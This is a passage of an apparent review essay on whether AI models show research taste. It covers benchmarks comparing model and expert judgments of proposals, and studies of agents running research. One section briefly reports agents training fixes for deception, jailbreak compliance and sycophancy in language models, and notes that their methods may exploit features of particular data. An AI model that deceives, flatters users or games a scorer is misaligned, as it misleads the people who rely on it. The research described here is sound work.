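Baig and colleagues call this expert accuracy, but it measures agreement between experts, and the estimate is uncertain. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so they had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The overall estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs they discarded to keep within the limit of ten. One researcher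 also supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers.

Agreement matters so much because it limits what any model could score. Suppose each researcher picks the more popular proposal of a pair with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.62, so a model that always picked the popular choice would match a given researcher only about 62% of the time. Agreement on the filtered pairs is 77%, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.87. These pairs therefore give a model something to learn, and one that predicted expert opinion very well could score above 77%. However, the filtering leaves close choices out of the benchmark.

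### Why the models score near chance

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 scored 58%, and the average was about 52%. If 19 people judged the 92 pairs by tossing coins, the best would also be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's score alone is therefore weak evidence that it can judge proposals better than chance.

Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is slightly better evidence. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

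Opus 5 scored only 51% at predicting which proposals researchers would prefer, although it roughly matched human experts at choosing experiments on *TasteVal*. Being good at improving a given score apparently doesn't make a model good at predicting researchers' preferences. This counts against the idea that taste is one general ability that models gain as they become more capable.

Models have difficulty partly because they give too much weight to the motivating question. The researchers and the models received the same instructions, which were to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough and to judge the proposal itself. The table gives the accuracy of four models with and without the question.

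| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 65% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

When both proposals answered the same question and the models could see that question, the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores of 22% and 31% suggest that they consistently preferred something the researchers didn't value. Their explanations indicate that they often chose whichever proposal answered the question more directly. There are only 18 such pairs, so the exact scores are unreliable.

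Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders, but the models whose probabilities changed most still tended to be less accurate.

Another result suggests that the models had useful information but weighed it badly. Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to carry out. The models' novelty ratings correlated between 0.36 and 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but had almost no relation to the models' own stated preferences. The models mostly chose the proposal they rated more important, and those importance ratings hardly predicted what researchers preferred. Always choosing the proposal rated more novel might have matched the researchers' preferences more often. But Baig and colleagues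 found this pattern in the same 92 pairs, and novelty may matter more than usual when every proposal comes from one AI model.

Instructions also helped. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' scoring guide and 60% with it. Adding examples of past judgments raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as favoring techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

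### Whether the comparison was fair

A commenter on the LessWrong post presenting the benchmark objected that the human researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. He questioned the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers, because the researchers' agreement was clearly better than chance only after discussion.

One of the creators accepted both facts. He argued that giving a model more time to reason is a fairer match for the researchers' discussion than having several copies of it simulate a discussion, because a capable model should use the extra time more efficiently. He also conceded that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

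The difference matters for the objection to AI copies. With the same requirements for confidence and score gap, researchers judging proposals for different questions agreed 59% of the time before discussion and 79% after it. A single researcher's first impression may be no better than Fable 5's, though the 59% figure and Fable 5's come from different sets of pairs. The benchmark shows that models don't match the considered views of confident experts, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the typical researcher reading a proposal alone.

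Nobody has reported whether discussion would help the models. Copies of one model would all have the same knowledge, whereas 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Different models might correct one another more often. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and the models couldn't search the web, so neither had much chance to form a considered opinion.

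In a small trial in December 2025, the creators entered two AI-written proposals, the best of 40, in the first round of selection for the fellowship. The reviewers didn't know that an AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th of 74 and the other came last. The creators take this partly as a sign that AI can write good proposals and partly as a sign that hurried reviewing has limits.

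### Better designs for less valuable questions

*TASTE* uses one verdict on a whole proposal, so it can't show whether a model misjudges the question or the method. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated the two in political science. Their test, SnyderBench, compares AI proposals with the work of James Snyder, a leading political economist who was Hall's doctoral adviser and has often coauthored papers with him.

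Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to combine an important question with a design that could answer it. Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then made 15 attempts. Together, the models produced over 260 usable proposals.

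Human and AI graders then saw one of these proposals beside a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. The humans were doctoral candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. Blinding is important because, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, experts who know an AI wrote a paper may prefer the approach they took themselves.

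For each pair, the graders first chose the design that would more convincingly answer its own research question. They then chose the study that would teach more about an important question or mechanism in American politics, assuming that nobody knew the answers yet. That assumption was meant to stop Snyder's older findings from seeming less valuable because they are now familiar.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which doesn't show whether the policy caused any difference in outcomes. Nearly all the models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule affects some people and not others. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its comparisons on design,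 and that Anthropic's newest models also beat Snyder, but by a smaller margin.

The results for questions were very different. According to 杨, no model released before 2026 won more than 50% of these comparisons, and neither did any OpenAI model, including Astra 6.2. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder.

The 93% figure probably overstates the advantage in design. Snyder wrote many of the papers decades ago, and standards have changed since. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) classified 91,632 articles from 2003 to 2023 and found that studies built around natural experiments and similar designs became more common. A model trained on recent work learns these methods from the whole field. Snyder had also already carried out his studies, whereas a proposal can rely on data that turn out to be missing or on a natural experiment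 that fails on inspection.

Carrying out the study well is a further difficulty. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a University of Zurich project in which AI agents evaluate government policies using public data. An AI checker reviewed 1,000 of the resulting papers and found at least one severe error in 842 of them.

Good designs and weak questions may also have a common cause. Natural experiments are often easiest to find for narrow questions, such as the effect of one rule on one kind of election. A model that starts with a clean design and then looks for a question to fit it will do well on design and badly on the question. Fable 5.1's results would fit a different balance between the two, since Anthropic's models did somewhat worse on design. Researchers could test this explanation by asking models for the most important question first and for a design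 only afterwards.

A model that scores below 50% against Snyder could still be as good as an ordinary researcher, or better. Snyder is one of the best in the field, and the comparison uses some of his most successful papers. A typical political scientist would probably lose to them too, perhaps more often than the models did.

### When graders do not agree

Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They therefore doubt that a model could outperform people on this measure, and they suggest that a question in political science may be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it.

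The second suggestion doesn't fit the test well. The graders didn't know which proposal came from a human, so they could only reward human authorship by guessing it from the text. Also, if they had no shared preference, each model should have won about half of its comparisons on questions, but most won fewer.

A weak shared preference could explain both findings. Suppose each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 60% of the time. A model then wins only 40% of its comparisons, a clear loss over several hundred. But two graders looking at the same pair agree just 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is too close to chance to tell apart with a modest number of graders. The AI graders may also account for much of the models' losses, since they could share a preference that the human graders don't have.

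### What citations reward

*TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, instead of expert judges. It draws on papers from early 2024 about training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It keeps 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranks them by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months.

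The AI models saw a short description of each paper's main idea and repeatedly chose between two papers. A ranking calculated from these choices was then compared with the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when told to predict citations. Longer descriptions of 25 of the papers, with 300 to 400 words that covered technical methods, hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read entire introductions and methods sections, its ranking scored 0.525, where 1 is a perfect match, but introductions often discuss the results, which may have raised the score.

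These models date from 2025. No human researchers took the test, and its creators concluded only that the models' taste was not superhuman. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the test left out most of the ideas that failed to attract interest, just as studies of funded grants leave out the proposals reviewers liked least. The test would therefore give a model little credit for recognising hopeless ideas.

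The creators chose citation velocity because it favours improvements that many others can quickly use. That is one kind of merit, but fame and fashion also bring citations quickly. Others may take years to follow up a paper that opens a new line of research, so such a paper could score poorly over 15 months.

Fields also differ in what they reward. Torreblanca and colleagues found that political scientists cite studies based on natural experiments and similar designs more than other studies. These studies probably deserve some of the extra citations, since they give better evidence about causes. But a model could then predict citations partly by recognising a respected method, without assessing whether the question matters. SnyderBench has a related weakness, because Hall and Myers used highly cited papers as their human standard.

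### Missing judgment or missing agreement

These results could mean that AI models lack judgment about questions. *TASTE* supports this reading best, because there the experts did agree and the models mostly didn't follow them. On the 63 pairs where the other researchers sided with the preferred answer, Fable 5 was right 64% of the time and Kimi K3 57%. The models' failures also look like errors rather than differences of opinion, because swapping the order of two proposals could change which one a model preferred.

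The other reading is that experts share too little judgment for a model to match. Before filtering, the safety researchers agreed about as often as two coin tosses would, and SnyderBench's graders showed no consistent agreement about questions. If so, a low score is weak evidence about the model, and the objection's fifth premise, that AI lacks taste, would mean that AI lacks something experts haven't been shown to share.

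The reasons for disagreement help choose between the readings. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions. In about a third, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know the earlier work, or both found the text confusing. Another 23% came from different factual expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Only 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. If this classification is roughly right, most disagreements weren't about what makes research valuable. More careful reading could settle some of them and experiments could settle others, so low agreement doesn't mean that no judgment can be correct.

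The evidence therefore favours the first reading for AI safety proposals on which experts are confident, but it is too weak to favour either reading for political science questions. It doesn't show that human experts choose well in either field, since several people can agree on a proposal that produces nothing useful. When researchers at Stanford carried out 43 ideas for language research, experts' scores for the proposals were almost unrelated to the scores of the finished projects.

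Training models to match expert preferences could also discourage unusual research. *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, in Times Higher Education, describes a study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared human reviews of papers with reviews by Claude. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of the pairs they judged. This shows that a model can write a useful critique of a finished paper, which is a different skill from predicting which unstarted project will matter. King and Worthington warn that AI's tendency to favour conventional ideas could make science more uniform. A model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of experts would be even more likely to reject an unusual question, including one that a few exceptional researchers would recognise as important.

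A better test would carry out both proposals in each pair and have people judge the results without knowing what the model had predicted. Distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses at random would take about 200 pairs, or 400 projects if each appears only once. At the 103 hours per project that the Stanford researchers needed, 400 projects would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. AI agents that could carry out the projects reliably would let the test be run with far less human labor, but it would still take years to learn whether some questions were worth pursuing.

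## Proposing new directions from the literature

In the tests described so far, the model received a score to improve or proposals to compare. Three benchmarks from October and November 2026 leave more of the choice to the model, which must decide what to test after reading a new paper, what a whole field should study next, or which of two directions a project should take.

### Five experiments from a new paper

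Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six AI models seven papers on language models, all released within the previous ten weeks, so there was little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, each model read the text and code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved a larger study. It did this once alone and once as a team of four copies, with two proposers, a critic and a lead that chose the final five. One provider refused one of the requests, which left 415 experiments.

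Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then attempted every experiment, including those the proposing agent had ranked last. This is the study's main strength, because it produced results for ideas that a laboratory would normally drop. Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one chip, and 412 of the 415 produced a result. Three AI auditors judged whether each one was sound and how valuable it was, and two AI judges looked for earlier work that had answered its question.

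Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new. A follow-up can easily be new when the original paper is only weeks old, so Kanke also had all six models list ten follow-ups to each paper without searching the literature. About 44% of the experiments matched something on those lists. Three AI reviewers separately picked out 126 experiments that went beyond the paper with an idea few or none of ten researchers would list, and 73 of these were also sound, valuable and new.

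| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | Non-obvious and beyond the paper | On a list of obvious follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 | 33 |

Astra and Sol proposed two thirds of the non-obvious experiments. The two Claude models' proposals stayed closer to the paper, but the reviewers recommended a larger study for them more often. The two smaller models, Luna and Muse Spark, often proposed experiments that ran properly but didn't settle the question. Luna's experiments were sound as often as Sol's, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave evidence for or against the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

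About 58% of the non-obvious experiments were sound, valuable and new, compared with 42% of the others. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since an idea that few people would think of is less likely to appear in earlier work. Two strong models also proposed most of the non-obvious experiments, which may explain some of the gap.

Few experiments opened a new direction. Reviewers judged that 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% started something the paper only hinted at. No human researchers took the test, so nobody knows whether people given the same 45 minutes of computing would have opened new directions more often.

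### Picking the best of five

Before any experiment ran, the agent set a threshold for its result and gave the probability that the result would pass. Kanke graded these forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passes, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

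The agents' forecasts scored 0.192 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for using the pass rate on the other papers as the forecast. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well, so reading code and literature gave the agents no measurable advantage in predicting their results. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a slightly better score of 0.179.

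Passing the threshold is a poor measure of an experiment's success, because each agent chooses its own. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the reviewers judged that all four results supported this hypothesis. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. Astra and Sol generally set stricter tests, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

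Each agent also ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Its top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the top-ranked experiment was the favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the one the agent had written down first (95% interval −8 to +15). Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank all five in roughly the order they had written them.

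The experiments that the agents ranked first were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they may not have ranked them carefully. Ranking matters little at this scale anyway, because a laboratory can afford to run all five experiments in a set. Proposing and running a set cost about $15 for a single researcher and $24 for a team.

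The main weakness of the study is that every label comes from an AI model. Opus 5.5 and Sol proposed experiments, wrote the code, judged novelty and served as two of the three auditors. The experiments they proposed have the two highest success rates in the table. The auditors didn't know who proposed each experiment, but they may favour ideas like their own. In the rankings, agents agreed more with models from the same company than with those from other companies.

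One check suggests that the auditors can spot mistakes. When Kanke had another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments, the auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals. Judgments of novelty look less reliable, because Opus 5.5 found earlier work that had largely settled the question for 28 of the 415 experiments, while Sol found it for 117.

### Anticipating a field's next papers

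Research proposals can be compared with what researchers later publish, a standard that doesn't depend on AI judges' opinions of value. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The study compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results provide little evidence about the larger models in *rTaste*.

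The citation score is the number of papers that two documents both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then decides whether a proposal agrees with a human paper under each heading. Agreement counts for more under headings where papers rarely agree.

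Zhong and colleagues set a human baseline by scoring the 2026 papers against one another in the same way. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents averaged about 26% of the human baseline for citations and 18% for ideas. Scores for ideas were low for both groups, at about 12% for the human papers and 2% for the agents.

The agents' proposals matched the problems in the 2026 papers more often than the approaches. Among the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another 2026 paper and 4% shared an approach. Proposals from Meta's Llama 4 Scout covered 7–12% of the papers' problems and about 1% of their approaches. Those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 1–2% of the problems and almost none of the approaches.

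This comparison favors the human authors, so it doesn't show that people are five times better at foreseeing research. Authors in 2026 could read and respond to one another's new papers, while the agents' literature stopped at 2025. Research groups also continue their own earlier projects, which an outsider can't easily predict. It would be fairer to compare the agents with human researchers who write proposals from the same literature.

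The smaller number of AI proposals doesn't explain the gap. Most AI populations had only 300 proposals, compared with thousands of human papers, but when Zhong and colleagues enlarged two models' populations to the size of the human one, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four that might have seen some of the 2026 papers.

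### Whether matching a field shows good taste

A model could match a field closely and still have poor taste, because matching a weak paper counts as much as matching a strong one. Zhong and colleagues accept this and say that matching measures whether models anticipate a community's choices, not scientific merit. Those choices may not be the best ones. For example, a model that perfectly anticipated biomedical research would reproduce its preference for molecules that are already heavily studied.

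The benchmark's own results are a stronger reason for doubt. Eleven experienced reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. For each model, the table shows the score for matching ideas and the reviewers' overall rating, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source | Idea matching | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
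| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |

Among the AI models, the ranking by reviewers' ratings is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by how well the proposals matched the field. The comparison is rough because reviewers saw only 16 proposals per model, and those came from different versions of the test than the matching scores here. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a higher matching score means better taste. Vague proposals may partly explain it, since a loosely worded problem matches many papers and still makes a poor plan.

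A proposal can also differ from the human approach without being worse. Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. A device with little memory keeps most experts in slow storage and fetches them when needed. In a 2026 paper, researchers trained the model to reuse recently chosen experts. One AI proposal had nearly the same idea and counted as a match. Another would leave the model unchanged and use the topic of the user's request to predict which experts to fetch in advance. It counted as a miss on approach, though nobody has shown that it would work less well.

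Zhong and colleagues used the expert review to check whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, and concluded that most were weaker ideas. Reviewers' ratings of the chance of success, also out of 100, partly support this conclusion.

| | AI proposals | 2026 papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a counterpart on the other side | 54.2 | 69.0 | 14.8 |
| Without a counterpart | 46.6 | 72.4 | 25.8 |

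The unmatched AI proposals scored lowest, 7.6 points below the matched ones, or about a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale. This difference explains only part of the widening gap between the AI proposals and the human papers. The rest comes from higher scores for the unmatched human papers. In overall rating, the two groups of AI proposals were almost equal, at 37.9 and 39.2.

Zhong and colleagues explain this result by suggesting that the agents can find a worthwhile problem but not a workable way to attack it. This fits the low agreement on approaches, but familiarity could produce the same result. Reviewers working in late 2026 may already have seen an approach succeed if a published paper used it, whereas an unpublished approach would look riskier even if it was equally good.

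The comparison with human papers has two further problems. Reviewers saw each document's title, abstract and summary, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, while a proposal has no results to report yet. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so any distrust of AI could have lowered the proposals' scores.

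### Similar ideas from many copies

AI agents often converge on the same ideas. One paper in *rTaste* presented a faster way to generate text, with an argument in the appendix that the method was correct. All eight agents built from the four larger models wrote down the same check of that argument as their first experiment.

Zhong and colleagues measured this on a larger scale by calculating the share of each proposal that its closest neighbours did not repeat. The human papers scored 84% to 88%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19% when its agents were given only a field to work in. In automated research, 1,136 proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. Building a new benchmark made up 27% of the methods in those proposals, compared with 7% in the human papers.

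Changing the instructions largely fixed the narrow choice of tasks. When each DeepSeek agent received its own topic and could read what others had already proposed, the proposals covered 192 tasks, up from 36. This helps a company that wants many distinct ideas for a judge to choose from. But the more varied proposals matched barely more human ideas than before, and they paired tasks with methods quite differently from the way researchers do.

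Models from different companies also share preferences. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models the goal and results of a finished project and asked which of two directions it should take next. One direction came from the future work suggested in the project's paper and the other from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs, drawn from 19 machine-learning papers, in both orders.

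The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of the pairs and the alternative in both orders for 15% to 36%. For the rest, their answer changed with the order. If each model had preferred the alternative on its own random selection of pairs, at least four models would have shared that preference on about 11 pairs. They shared it on 24. Using several models from different companies therefore gives less variety of opinion than their number suggests.

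Trehan and Chopra don't rank the models by these figures, because neither direction is known to be better. Choosing the option worded more like the project description would pick the authors' direction 80% of the time, more often than any model did. In a pilot, ten people, most with a bachelor's degree, chose it 61% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the models'.

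One pair shows that disagreement can be reasonable. A project had trained a system to generate research ideas and carry them out automatically. Over 90% of the ideas ran, but training had pushed the system towards simple ideas, and more complex ones failed more often. Claude Opus 4.5 judged execution good enough and proposed changing the training objective. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, concluded that failures on complex ideas were limiting the system and proposed a better execution agent, as the researchers had.

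When models preferred the alternative, they often chose testing a method at larger scale or in more settings over applying or modifying it. Trehan and Chopra warn against reading this as a general preference, since they didn't adjust for how often each kind of direction was offered. The individual preferences were fairly stable. Between 67% and 81% stayed the same after small changes to the instructions, and 73% stayed the same when the question was which direction the authors would choose.

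### Extending a framework or replacing it

Alvin Djajadikerta makes a deeper objection in Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, arguing that AI can only extend the scientific frameworks it has learned from. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing prediction errors on data that people have already sorted into categories, so they become very good at using those categories but aren't trained to replace them.

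The essay's example is William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. He found that low-lying districts suffered most and blamed bad air that collected there, but the real cause was that those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted deaths better than he did, but it would not have found this cause because the records were organised around air.

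Better prediction may also fail to identify the better theory. Around 1905, most physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, although experiments had failed to detect it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, while Einstein dropped it. At first both theories explained the known experiments about equally well, but Einstein's led to far more results, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

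This second example is a good argument against tests that reward only accurate prediction, because such a test would have given Lorentz and Einstein about the same score in 1905. The example of Farr is weaker evidence about current AI agents. His records misled human doctors too, and an agent able to request new data could request each household's water source. Language models are also trained on accounts of many frameworks, including how earlier ones failed. None of this shows that they would propose a new framework, but the way they learn doesn't rule it out.

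The essay also draws on examples of people who were right to leave the accepted framework. Many others have rejected a scientific consensus and been wrong, so a scientist with good taste has to recognise when the existing framework is the problem, not just be willing to reject it.

The small share of new directions in *rTaste* fits the objection, but that test asked for brief follow-ups to a single paper, which are unlikely to contain a new framework. A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before a major change in theory, show it the results that puzzled scientists at the time, and see whether it proposes anything like the later theory. Even if the objection is right, AI could speed up the large amount of research done within existing frameworks.

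### Detecting a good unpopular choice

*IdeaTaste*'s matching score can't detect a good idea that the field ignores, because there is no paper for it to match. It also gives almost no credit for anticipating the most important papers, because each paper counts equally. In its machine learning systems area, which has 5,188 human papers, an AI population that fully anticipated the ten most important and nothing else would score about 0.2% on ideas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.9% there without any such achievement.

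The expert reviewers could have rewarded an unpopular idea, but they were predicting whether an idea would succeed. Such predictions were almost unrelated to results when Stanford researchers carried out 43 ideas. Trehan and Chopra's test shows when a model chooses a different direction from the authors, but nobody carries out both directions to see which is better.

*rTaste* comes closest, because it also ran the experiments that agents ranked last. It can reveal a good small experiment that its proposer undervalued, but it can't do this for a direction that needs months of work before it shows promise. Even for small experiments, it relies on AI auditors to recognise the value, and they ranked obvious follow-ups higher. The AI models that judged the proposals in advance were also less likely than a random pick to put a non-obvious experiment first, although the non-obvious ones turned out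 at least as well as the others. A company that used such models to filter its ideas would tend to lose the unusual ones.

Researchers could look for good unpopular choices by randomly selecting some of the proposals that reviewers rated poorly and no paper matched, then carrying them out. They could also wait five or ten years and check whether any model had anticipated the 2026 papers that mattered most, particularly those that few people noticed at first.

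## Who chooses the direction where AI agents already do research

Researchers have begun to let AI agents run whole research projects. This tests in practice two of the objection's premises, that carrying out research is becoming cheap and that current AI systems lack research taste. Three studies from 2026 gave agents days to work on a single problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a separate project from the work on predicting which of two ideas will win, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents how a weak model could help train a strong one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents correct faults such as deception in language models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers.

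| Problem | Who chose the question | Who chose the experiments | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model training a strong one | People | Agents, some with a starting direction from people | An automatic score |
| Ten faults in language models | People, who also chose the benchmarks | Agents, some with a starting idea from people | Benchmarks and AI audits |
| Two unpublished papers | The papers' authors | Agents | The papers' authors |

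### Agents with a score to improve

The first problem is a small version of one people may later face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. On the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. The teacher made mistakes, and the agents had to find a training method that let the student outperform the teacher without seeing the correct answers.

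A method scores 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as one trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they worked a total of 800 hours, while the two people only adapted known methods. The agents could also submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, so their best score is probably partly due to luck.

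Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set it up badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models.

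Chen and colleagues covered ten faults, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method was given about 30 minutes of training on one chip and scored on three to five public benchmarks. Methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities were rejected. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

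For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

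The two studies strongly support the premise that execution is cheap, at least for small experiments. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour on AI use for each agent, and they paid the human researchers $150. The studies are weaker evidence about taste, because when a score ranks hundreds of attempts automatically, a group can find a good method even if most of its choices are poor.

### Whether a starting direction from people helps

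Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different, loosely described direction to start from, and gave a second team of nine no direction. The first team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents in the second team soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers.

More detailed guidance made the results worse. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, many sounded principled but didn't work, and agents wasted computing power on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad results. Agents also did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of steps than when they organised their own work. When left to organise it themselves, they tended to test a doubtful assumption using little computing power before starting a full run, as an experienced researcher would.

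Wen and colleagues conclude that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether agents need taste or just diversity. Diversity could plausibly be enough for their problem, where a training run took less than two hours. It would not help a company that has thousands of diverse ideas and can run only 50 experiments.

Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human directions. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents' methods were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, yet the scores kept rising.

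The newer model may need less guidance, or papers on well-known faults may already point to a good approach. Every run in Chen and colleagues' main experiments began with a survey of earlier research, and they attribute the similarity of the methods to the dominant papers in it. When they left the survey out of a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, though this compares only one run of each version. Published human research therefore influenced the direction even of the runs that started without a human idea.

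### Agents without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent without giving it a score to optimize. They worked with the researchers behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the character of the data given to a model for tables has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate credit for chips. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

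The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called its methodological choices "bizarre". The agent had apparently picked the personality traits by hand and trained on a small dataset without much justification. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had concluded that no working warning signal existed after trying a few that failed. Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

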